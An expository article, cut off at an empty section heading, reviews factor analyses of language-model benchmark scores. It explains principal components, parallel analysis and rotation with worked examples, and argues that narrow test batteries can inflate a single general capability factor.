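# Benchmark coverage bias in factor analyses of AI capabilities

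## From benchmark scores to latent factors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside testers run language models through dozens of them, covering tasks such as graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software. Since 2023, researchers have also analyzed the scores themselves using factor analysis, a method psychologists devised in the early twentieth century for intelligence tests. They use it to look for a small number of unobserved variables that would explain the correlations among many observed ones. Most of these studies find that one or a few such variables explain most of the differences between models.

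This result may not hold for AI capability as a whole, because the tests in these studies are mostly short, text-based and without an opponent. The dimension that separates strong from weak models on these tests may also govern untested skills, such as persuading a sceptic, catching a liar, handling objects or running a campaign for months. Or the result may owe a good deal to coverage bias, the distortion in conclusions about general capabilities that arises when tests over-represent some kinds of skill and omit others. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what the method does with a table of scores, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

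### The score matrix and the positive manifold

The table, called the score matrix, has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The benchmarks together are the test battery, and the models are the model population. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) built a score matrix from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026, with 421 model configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Such tables have missing scores because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Only 96 of Zhu's configurations had all 12 scores, and the main results are based on those.

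Benchmarks come in different units, so the analyst first standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Every benchmark then has mean 0 and variance 1. This removes information about how hard each benchmark is and how well models do on it in absolute terms, leaving only the differences between models.

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 0.7 between a mathematics test and a coding test means that models that score high on one tend to score high on the other, not that the two tasks are similar. When every pair of tests correlates above zero, the matrix shows a positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies this definition to AI. It comes from intelligence research, where Charles Spearman reported the pattern in people in 1904.

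Language models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. All of Zhu's benchmark pairs correlate positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median correlation of 0.73 in its own collection. This figure depends little on subject, at 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. Such a small gap weakens the case for separate abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates as highly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores give little reason to think models have a distinct mathematical ability.

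### The factor model

Suppose a single latent factor f lies behind the scores. The model's standardised score on test j is then

z_j = λ_j f + ε_j

where λ_j is the loading, the strength of the link between test and factor, and ε_j is whatever is peculiar to that test. The model assumes that these leftovers correlate neither with the factor nor with each other. It follows that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72.

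For several uncorrelated factors, collect the loadings in a matrix Λ, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. The whole table of correlations R then splits in two:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

The first term is the part that the common factors produce. Ψ is diagonal, with one entry per test. A test's communality is the share of its variance that the common factors explain, which equals the sum of its squared loadings. Its uniqueness is the remaining share. With one factor, a loading of 0.9 means a communality of 0.81 and a uniqueness of 0.19. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this form to benchmarks. Zhu allows the factors to correlate, which adds a matrix in the middle of the first term.

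Maimon and colleagues treat uniqueness (Ψ) as task-specific noise, but it also includes any real skill that only one test in the battery requires. If a battery has one persuasion test and eleven mathematics tests, any skill specific to persuasion ends up in Ψ, because no other test requires it.

Kearns distinguishes between exploratory and confirmatory ways of fitting the model. In an exploratory analysis, the researcher allows every test to load on every factor and estimates the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first sets some loadings to zero, based on a theory of which factors each test measures, and then checks whether the resulting model fits the data.

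Many AI papers use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variance, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. It doesn't separate shared variance from unique variance, so a component includes some variance unique to single tests, whereas a common factor reflects only the variance that tests share. Van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, complain that applied researchers frequently confuse the two methods. This is an easy mistake to make in the AI literature, where Krakauer's "G-factor", for example, is a first principal component. Percentages of variance explained may therefore not be comparable between papers.

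### Three tests by hand

Take three tests, A, B and C, in which every pair correlates at 0.7.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

In PCA, the best weighted sum gives the three tests equal weights, because nothing distinguishes them. Multiplying the table by the weights (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4 in each row, which is the same set of weights multiplied by 2.4. Weights that the table only rescales are called an eigenvector, and the multiplier is the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue equals the variance that the component captures when the weights have unit length. Each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3 and the first component captures 2.4/3, or 80%, of it. The other two eigenvalues are 0.3 each. For example, the weights (1, −1, 0), which contrast A with B, are multiplied by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

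If we fit one common factor to the same table, any two loadings must multiply to 0.7, so each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. Each communality is 0.7 and each uniqueness is 0.3. The factor accounts for 2.1 of the 3 units of variance, or 70% of the total. It also accounts for 100% of the shared variance, because there is no other common factor. So 80%, 70% and 100% are all correct figures for the same table. Zhu's paper also reports percentages of both total and common variance. The first principal component accounts for 79.4% of total variance, and the first factor in a three-factor solution accounts for 74.5% of common variance. Zhu notes that with only one factor, the second figure would be 100% by construction.

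If p tests all correlate with each other at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r. For Zhu's 12 tests, with a mean correlation of 0.79, this formula gives about 9.7, close to the 9.53 that Zhu computed. The headline percentage therefore mostly restates the average correlation.

The 80% is a share of the differences between these models' scores on these tests, not of intelligence or of what a model can do. A task that all models fail equally, or that they all pass, has no variance and contributes nothing, however important it may be. This is why Krakauer calls a saturated benchmark useless for factor analysis. The choice of models matters too. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, so a set that runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) will produce high correlations almost entirely because of its range of release dates.

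### How many factors, and what to call them

Twelve tests always yield twelve components, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. The oldest common rule, named after the statistician Henry Kaiser, keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, because a standardised test has a variance of 1 and a component with a smaller eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single test. In the example, the rule keeps the component with an eigenvalue of 2.4 and drops the two with eigenvalues of 0.3.

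The rule keeps too many factors because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1 in a finite sample, even where no further factor exists. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and takes the 95th percentile (or sometimes the mean) of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on. These are the thresholds, and the analyst keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the threshold of the same rank. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue (9.53) exceeds its threshold of 1.79, but the second (0.91) falls below its threshold of 1.57, so one factor remains.

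Parallel analysis can also report too many factors. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of survey answers, each designed to have a single dimension. Kaiser's rule very often reported extra dimensions. Parallel analysis did so less often, but still at a high rate in some common conditions, such as surveys with more than eight questions. The simulated answers were on five-step scales, so these error rates may not apply to benchmark scores. Parallel analysis could also miss a real factor. With a threshold of 1.57, a second factor must account for more than one and a half tests' worth of variance to count, and with only 96 models, a real but modest factor could easily be missed.

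The number of factors retained varies more across studies than the data do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that explains 75% of the variance, the only one retained under parallel analysis. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explains almost 70% and retains up to three. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a target of 85% of cumulative variance and retained eight. A claim that AI has one dimension of ability, or eight, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the retention rule.

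The calculation returns only loadings, so a person (or, for Maimon and colleagues, a language model) has to look at the tests with the highest ones and choose a label. The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a harmless example in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Ten attributes of cars reduce to two components that explain 83% of the variance, which Shalizi reads as size and a range from minivan to sports car. These labels are sensible, but they depend on knowing about cars. The second component in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* was harder to label. It had high weights on tasks where a model operates software and negative weights on vision and mathematics. The author first interpreted it as a profile of skills. A colleague looked at the same numbers and linked it to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, which filled the top five places. On that interpretation,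 the component reflects a company's priorities.

With two or more factors, the rotation problem is another reason for caution, a mathematical one that Shalizi explains in *Factor Models in Statistics* (2015). If two mathematics tests load 0.8 on a first factor and 0 on a second, and two writing tests do the reverse, the natural names for the factors are "mathematics" and "writing". After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, all four tests load 0.57 on the first factor, while on the second the mathematics tests load 0.57 and the writing tests −0.57. The natural names then become "general ability" and "mathematics versus writing". Both versions imply the same correlations, including zero correlation between mathematics and writing, so no amount of data from those four tests can favour one over the other.

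### A summary or a cause

Researchers on human intelligence call the general factor g, and Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of the term. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern that test scores correlate and one dimension summarises them well. Psychological g is a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly on all the tests. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indices in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. When the readings of many mediocre thermometers are factor-analysed, the factor is temperature, which caused the readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it does not cause companies to prosper.

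Factor analysis cannot tell the two apart. If all the correlations are positive, a theorem of linear algebra (Perron–Frobenius) guarantees that the leading factor can have positive loadings on every test, so finding such a factor adds no information beyond the positive correlations themselves. A single factor can also account for a substantial share of the variance in random data. When Shalizi drew 1,000 random tables of positive correlations for five imaginary tests, a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. In benchmark data the leading factor often describes much more than that, which means that the correlations are strong as well as positive. That strength needs an explanation, but a single underlying ability is only one of the possible explanations.

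Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, found another explanation in the 1910s, in which each test draws on a sample of many independent abilities. For example, thirteen unrelated abilities of equal weight can produce the three-test table above. All three tests use four of the abilities, and each pair of tests shares three more that the third test does not use. Each test then uses ten abilities, any two tests share seven, and every correlation is 7/10. The first eigenvalue is 2.4 and the loadings are 0.84, as before, though no single ability accounts for more than a tenth of any score.

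Van der Maas and colleagues add a third account, mutualism, in which abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as language and reasoning do. They show that a mutualism model with equal interactions implies the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Research on people has not settled which account is right. Critics of Thomson object that some very narrow tests load highly on g, which is odd if high loadings come from broad sampling. A century of work on g as a cause has also produced no agreement about what g is. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues favour a modern version of the sampling view. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), they attribute part of the problem to a habit of mistaking statistical models for psychological theories.

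Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities for language models, a "deep" world and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

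The difference between the two explanations matters most for skills outside the battery. Even a real common cause may not extend to them, just as thermometers agree because temperature is real but don't measure humidity. On Thomson's account, a new test's correlation with the battery depends entirely on the abilities they share. A fourth test that used seven of A's ten abilities and three new ones would correlate with A at 0.7. If it instead used ten abilities outside the original thirteen, it would correlate with A, B and C at zero, and the 80% result from analyzing those three tests would be unchanged.

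## Published factor analyses and the tests they used

Whether published analyses missed skills in this way depends on the tests they used. Few of the researchers listed abilities and then looked for tests of each. Most used existing scores from a public leaderboard, so the people who ran the leaderboards had in effect chosen the tests.

### The first analyses, 2023–2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used data from HELM, a public suite of language-model tasks, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They started with 34 tasks and dropped those with many missing scores, one near-duplicate, and some with no clear cognitive basis. That left 27 tasks and 29 models, from the GPT-3 family of 2020 to models that Cohere released in early 2023. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. To decide how many factors to keep, they used the Hull method, which weighs goodness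 of fit against the number of factors. This gave three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the factors explain 82% of the variance, and none explains more than 33%.

With only 29 models, the estimates are imprecise. For example, the correlation between model size and the reasoning factor is 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.73. The three-factor model also fits poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, below the common threshold of 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected this with such a small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with few cases, and it grouped the tasks in much the same way.

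The language-modelling factor is the most interesting one for the question of coverage. It is based mainly on four tests, most of which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of raw English text. Models with instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests) did worse on this factor (r = −0.50) and better on reasoning (r = 0.44). HELM happened to include such text-prediction tests, but later batteries mostly don't, so an analysis of those batteries could not find this factor even if it still separated models.

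*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor that explained 85% of the variance. The main dataset covered 1,232 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It began with 60 subtests, 57 of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from virology to marketing. After Ilić removed the subtests on which too many models scored no better than guessing, 22 remained. Of these, 19 came from MMLU, so the battery was close to being one exam with its subjects counted as separate tests. The subtests correlate at 0.84 on average, which is enough to produce the high percentage. A second dataset, covering 88 models and ten language-understanding tasks from the GLUE leaderboard, has the same average correlation and also gives 85%.

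Three retention rules indicated one factor for the larger dataset, and parallel analysis indicated two. Ilić kept one, partly because the two factors correlated at 0.8. Only one test, TruthfulQA, loaded mainly on the second factor. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and it also had the lowest loading on the general factor, at 0.57 against an average of 0.92. It was the test least like the others, and as the only one of its kind it could not support a factor of its own.

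Ilić also drew two random, non-overlapping batteries of ten subtests, extracted a general factor from each, and correlated the models' scores on the two factors. The average correlation over 100 repetitions was 0.99. However, 57 of the 60 subtests came from MMLU, so a random battery of ten contains 9.5 MMLU subtests on average. The result is good evidence that different parts of MMLU rank models similarly, but it provides no evidence about skills that those parts don't test.

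In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac based their choice of tests on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which divides human intelligence into about 16 broad abilities. They picked tests for four of these: fluid reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They cut 3,862 leaderboard models to 591 by removing near-copies. All 12 tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

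The four planned abilities did not emerge. Instead, a bifactor model fitted acceptably. In this model, every test loads on a general factor, and some also load on a narrower factor that is uncorrelated with it. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, and the only narrower factor combines knowledge with reading. Nine of the 12 tests again came from MMLU. The three knowledge tests correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are nearly interchangeable. Ilić and Gignac concede that similar tests may have inflated the general factor somewhat. They also note that they could not include visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed because the leaderboard had no tests of them.

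About half of the fall from 85% to 66% comes from moving some shared variance from the general factor to the narrower one. With 12 tests and a mean correlation of 0.73, the formula for equal correlations gives a first component of about 75%, roughly midway between the two figures. The other half comes from lower correlations, which don't necessarily mean that the more varied battery measures more distinct skills. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of elementary mathematics questions with 51 and 41 items. Short tests are noisy, and noise lowers correlations whatever the tests measure.

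Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence". Gignac and a colleague had argued earlier that intelligence tests need novel problems, and that models trained on vast amounts of text may show achievement or expertise instead. The 2024 paper leaves open which of these the factor reflects. The distinction matters here because achievement extends only as far as the training behind it, so a strong achievement factor would give little reason to expect a high score on an unfamiliar kind of task.

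In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) set out to predict scores on difficult tasks from scores on standard ones. They applied PCA to 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) and eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Ruan et al. call these three components general, reasoning and programming capability. Only one of the eight benchmarks tests programming, so the third component probably reflects mostly that test. PCA allows a component to rest largely on one test, whereas a common factor model would count much of the same variance as unique to that test. Ruan et al. warn that such an analysis depends heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

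Ruan and colleagues' predictions are the best evidence in this early work that a narrow battery can help predict performance on tests outside it. They used the components to predict how well models would do on two suites of agent tasks, in which a model acts over several steps, and a fit to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's results. But the predictions relied mostly on programming ability, which the battery already tested. In Thomson's terms, the new tests shared abilities with the old ones, so the success is weaker evidence about tasks that don't share those abilities.

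### Analyses with more structure

Maimon and colleagues ran their own tests instead of downloading scores. They gave 44 text tasks to 60 instruction-tuned models. The open models among these were fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In 25 tasks the model chose from fixed options, and in the other 19 it wrote text that another language model graded. Their analysis retained eight factors: general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgment, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

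Some of these factors are much better supported than others. Nine tests load on general language understanding at 0.78 or more. The strongest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, for CivilComments, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic online comments. The factor therefore explains about 14% of the variance in that test (0.38 squared). The next strongest positive loading is 0.33, for MMLU, which is mostly an exam in academic subjects. Two negative loadings are slightly larger in size than MMLU's: −0.35 for BigBench, a broad collection of tasks, and −0.34 for a news-summarising task. Burnell and colleagues also included CivilComments, and in their analysis it loaded at 0.83 on reasoning. These results give little support to the label "social and ethical judgment".

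Even a much stronger factor of this kind would measure social judgment, not social influence. A model that correctly flags an insulting comment has not shown that it can persuade anyone. Influence involves another party who can respond, resist or change their mind, and written questions with an answer key don't include one. The battery didn't cover persuasion, though someone who reads "social" in a list of eight skills could easily assume it did.

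Maimon and colleagues tested the stability of their solution by removing 30% of the models at random, and separately by removing one task at a time. The eight factors remained stable in both tests, and removing a task rotated them by no more than 2.4 degrees. Removing one of 44 text tasks shows whether the solution depends on that task, but like Ilić's random halves, it can't reveal a missing skill, which would require adding different kinds of tests. They also found that tasks tend to group by output format, with classification tasks on some factors and text generation on others. Some of the eight factors may therefore reflect how a test collects answers as much as the skill it requires.

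In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed performance on individual questions. They used more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and six benchmarks: instruction following, hard competition mathematics, graduate-level science, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, "soft reasoning" about written stories, and a harder version of MMLU. They repeatedly drew smaller samples from the thousands of questions, fitted confirmatory factor models to each sample, and combined the results.

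Hardy and colleagues compared six structures. The two simplest had either one general factor or six unrelated factors, one per benchmark. The other four allowed the benchmark factors to correlate, put a general factor above them, or used a bifactor model with or without correlations among the narrower factors. They checked how well each structure reproduced the correlations between questions and predicted answers held out from fitting. On a prediction scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the bifactor model scored 0.95 and the single general factor 0.90. The six unrelated factors also scored 0.95, but they fitted the correlations worst. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model for its balance of fit, prediction and simplicity. Scores on its general factor rise strongly with the size of the AI model.

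The narrower factors contain information that a single score would hide. Instruction tuning is associated with a higher score on the factor specific to instruction following and a lower score on the factor specific to soft reasoning. Which models rank highest also depends on the dimension used. Of the models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one stays in the top 1% when Hardy and colleagues rank by the general factor, though about 90% stay in the top 10%.

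In every structure that Hardy and colleagues tried, some pairs of questions were still more correlated than the factors could explain. This is their most troublesome finding for all factor analyses of benchmarks, because the factor model assumes that the residuals (the ε terms) are uncorrelated. Even seven factors did not capture all the structure in six text benchmarks. When they shuffled questions between benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so the benchmark names are only a partial guide to which questions belong together. The remaining correlations might come from shared question formats or other quirks of evaluation, or from skills that cut across benchmarks.

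The sample of 4,000 is also less varied than its size suggests. Many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they are not really independent cases. Hardy and colleagues adjust for who submitted each model in their later analyses, but no adjustment can add kinds of model that nobody submitted.

### Epoch AI's components, correlations and index

Epoch AI has a more varied collection, with tests of computer use, video understanding, spatial puzzles and computer-aided design as well as the usual science, mathematics and code. For its PCA, it kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. For models with several reasoning settings, it used the best score on each benchmark. Many scores were still missing, so it estimated each one from the five most similar cases, using a nearest-neighbour method.

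The first component captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that account for most of the weight, they range from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline and the rest look like noise. The second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", has its largest positive weights on The Agent Company, a test of office-style work (0.42), and two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35). Video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26) have negative weights. The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

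Epoch AI treats this as modest evidence that abilities are separate. Anthropic had worked hard on coding agents, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. All ten of those models date from 2024 and 2025, so this particular pattern may have faded since. A bigger concern is that missing scores were filled in with estimates based on similar cases. These estimates follow the pattern already in the table, which probably strengthens the first component and could hide a model with one unusual talent.

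The correlations between pairs of benchmarks avoid that problem because they use only real scores, but they can rest on very few models. The median of 0.73 comes from benchmarks that Epoch AI selected so that every pair had at least five models in common. Epoch AI cautions that the estimates rest on few observations and that there is some selection in which models get tested. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.98, so a single correlation in such a table can be almost uninformative. Some pairs share more than five models, and a median over many pairs is steadier than any one correlation.

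Epoch AI's page mentions both 15 and 17 benchmarks, and is inconsistent about whether correlations are higher within or between categories. Epoch AI's newsletter on the same analysis resolves both inconsistencies, giving 15 benchmarks and the higher correlation within categories. The categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". A small gap between the first three is interesting, but one would expect a good technical student to be able to do all three.

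These correlations are part of the case for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even when they have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, enough to fill about a fifth of the table. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

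C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fit estimates all three sets of numbers together, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses a Bayesian fit to add a range of uncertainty to each estimate. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the units. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but because their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, a model at 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second.

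The ECI assumes a single dimension, so it can't be evidence for one. Ho and colleagues say that one number does not capture a model's capabilities and that they chose to use one for simplicity. A fairer test is how well the ECI predicts actual scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores is 0.81. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and several scoring lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench.

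Two features of the method limit what the index can show about missing skills. In the Bayesian version, every slope has to be positive, so the formula cannot represent a test on which generally stronger models do worse. A test unrelated to the others would get a shallow slope and have little influence on the index. Epoch AI also leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, because it needs scores between 0 and 1. It notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

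*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, allows capabilities to vary along more than one dimension. It also adds groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. With this change alone, a single ranking no longer works, because most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science, while many models do the opposite. A version with four abilities predicts left-out scores much better than a version with one. The lab calls the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

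Those four names need some caution. Only 6% of the table has data, about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs gave different axes until the lab added assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as generalists at everything and new releases tending to improve on old ones. The benchmarks that best define the legacy axis have no results for models after mid-2024, so that axis may reflect when people stopped running certain tests more than it reflects a separate ability.

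### Why the answers run from one factor to eight

The most obvious difference between the studies is their mix of tests. In a battery made almost entirely of MMLU subtests, the first factor explained 85% of the variance, while in Epoch AI's more varied battery the first component explained about half. Coverage bias would produce this pattern, but the studies also differ in their models, methods and missing data. Some results also don't fit the pattern. For example, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used tests from a different tradition and still found a factor that explained 75% of the variance. Isolating the effect of coverage would require changing the tests while keeping everything else the same.

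Different rules for how many factors to keep can lead to different conclusions from similar data. Maimon and colleagues set a target of 85% of the variance, which a single factor reaches on Ilić's leaderboard data. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues kept explain 82%, so they would have needed a fourth to meet the same target.

The choice of rotation also affects the results. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which keeps factors uncorrelated and tries to give each one a few strong loadings. This spreads whatever all the tests share across several factors. Ilić avoided varimax because spreading it this way rules out a general factor in advance. Rather similar data can therefore be described as eight separate skills or as one dominant ability.

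One-factor and three-factor results can also describe capabilities at different levels of detail. The three factors in Burnell and colleagues' study are correlated, at 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning. If a single higher-order factor explains these correlations, each one must equal the product of the two factors' loadings on it. The loadings are then almost 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The study found that capabilities are "not monolithic", but its results are compatible with a general factor that would be hard to distinguish from comprehension. All of these numbers are imprecise because the study covered only 29 models.

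Finally, the studies used very different sets of models. Ruan and colleagues used only base models in their main analysis, so their data lacked the contrast between base and instruction-tuned models that appeared in HELM's language-modelling factor. A wide range of model sizes or release dates can also raise all the correlations between benchmarks at once, as Kearns and Krakauer both discuss.

The table compares the analyses, but its percentages come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. None of the batteries tested whether a model can persuade a real person, handle physical objects or pursue a goal for months, so the last column lists only other gaps.

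| Analysis | Models | Tests | Method | Dimensions kept | Variance explained | Also left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 HELM tasks | Exploratory factor analysis, Hull method | 3, correlated | 82% together | Coding, images |
| Ilić | 1,232; 88 | 22 subtests, 19 from MMLU; 10 GLUE tasks | Principal axis factoring, several retention rules | 1 | 85% in both | Coding, images |
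| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, of which 9 from MMLU | Confirmatory bifactor model | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% (general) | Visual processing, short-term memory, speed |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 benchmarks | PCA | 3 | Nearly 80% (first); about 97% together | Images; agent tasks, kept for prediction |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 text tasks | Principal axis factoring, varimax | 8, uncorrelated | At least 85% together (target) | Images, live interaction |
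| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Confirmatory, 6 structures compared | 1 general, 6 narrower | Judged by fit and prediction instead | Software work, images |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | PCA with missing scores filled in | 1, plus a borderline second | About half (first) | Elo-style contests |

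## What benchmarks cover, and why costly tests drop out

A coverage audit can check whether the gaps in these batteries come from the researchers' choice of leaderboards or are common to benchmarks in general. If they are common, a different leaderboard would not have helped much. The auditor maps benchmark items onto a list of skills or occupations and counts how many fall under each one. The list has to come from outside AI evaluation, because a list compiled from existing benchmarks would show no gaps.

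### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the US labour market. It covers 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, in which a model acts step by step in an interactive environment such as a web browser or a desktop. At least some of the tasks in each benchmark had to resemble real work. For the labour market, the paper uses O*NET, a US government database that sorts 1,016 occupations into 23 job families and describes work in terms of 41 activities, which the paper calls skills. These fall under four headings: information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

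To save money, Wang and colleagues mapped 10,288 of the tasks, drawing small batches from the larger benchmarks until new batches stopped adding categories. GPT-5, a language model, used each task's description to label it with every job family and skill it involved. People who checked samples of the labels agreed with them about nine times in ten.

The tasks are heavily concentrated in the "computer and mathematical" job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management gets 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%. Physical work can't explain these gaps, because Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The shares of examples are out of 19,179, which is more than the number of tasks mapped. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but 77% of tasks map to more than one job family, so a task probably counts once for each family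 it maps to. If so, management has about 270 matches and law about 60.

The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how much it relies on the skill. They rarely test interacting with others, which is part of almost every job. Only two of the 43 benchmarks are classed as social, with 3,900 tasks between them (5% of the total), and another two are classed as physical, with 490 tasks (0.7%).

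The audit's method accounts for part of the physical gap. Wang and colleagues looked for robotics benchmarks to add, but many test basic movements such as grasping and pushing, which don't correspond to any occupation. Others set the goal with a picture, so there is no written task to map. More robotics tests therefore exist than the audit suggests, though language models would not normally take them.

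Wang and colleagues still report that the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the skills (35 of 41), because they count a skill as covered if even one task maps to it. A set of 1,000 tasks could reach the same figure with 966 tasks on working with computers and one task on each of 34 other skills. A model's average score on that set would depend almost entirely on how well it worked with computers.

A benchmark can also touch a category easily. One of the physical benchmarks, which simulates everyday activities, touches nine of the 23 job families (39.1%) with just 50 tasks. Many O*NET skills don't specify whether the work is digital or physical, so an office task can count towards a skill that most workers use in physical work. A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily touch more categories. GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, touches 24 skills, more than any other benchmark in the audit. WebShop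 has 12,251 tasks, but the 300 that Wang and colleagues sampled touch only five skills.

Employment is a sensible measure of usefulness, but a weaker guide to which abilities the tests miss. Managers and programmers do different jobs, but a model might need much the same abilities for the digital parts of both. If so, adding management tasks would make a set of tests more representative of work without revealing a new dimension. The lack of interpersonal tasks is more serious, because those tasks involve another person's reactions, which few existing tests include.

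### Exam questions and the skills regulators ask about

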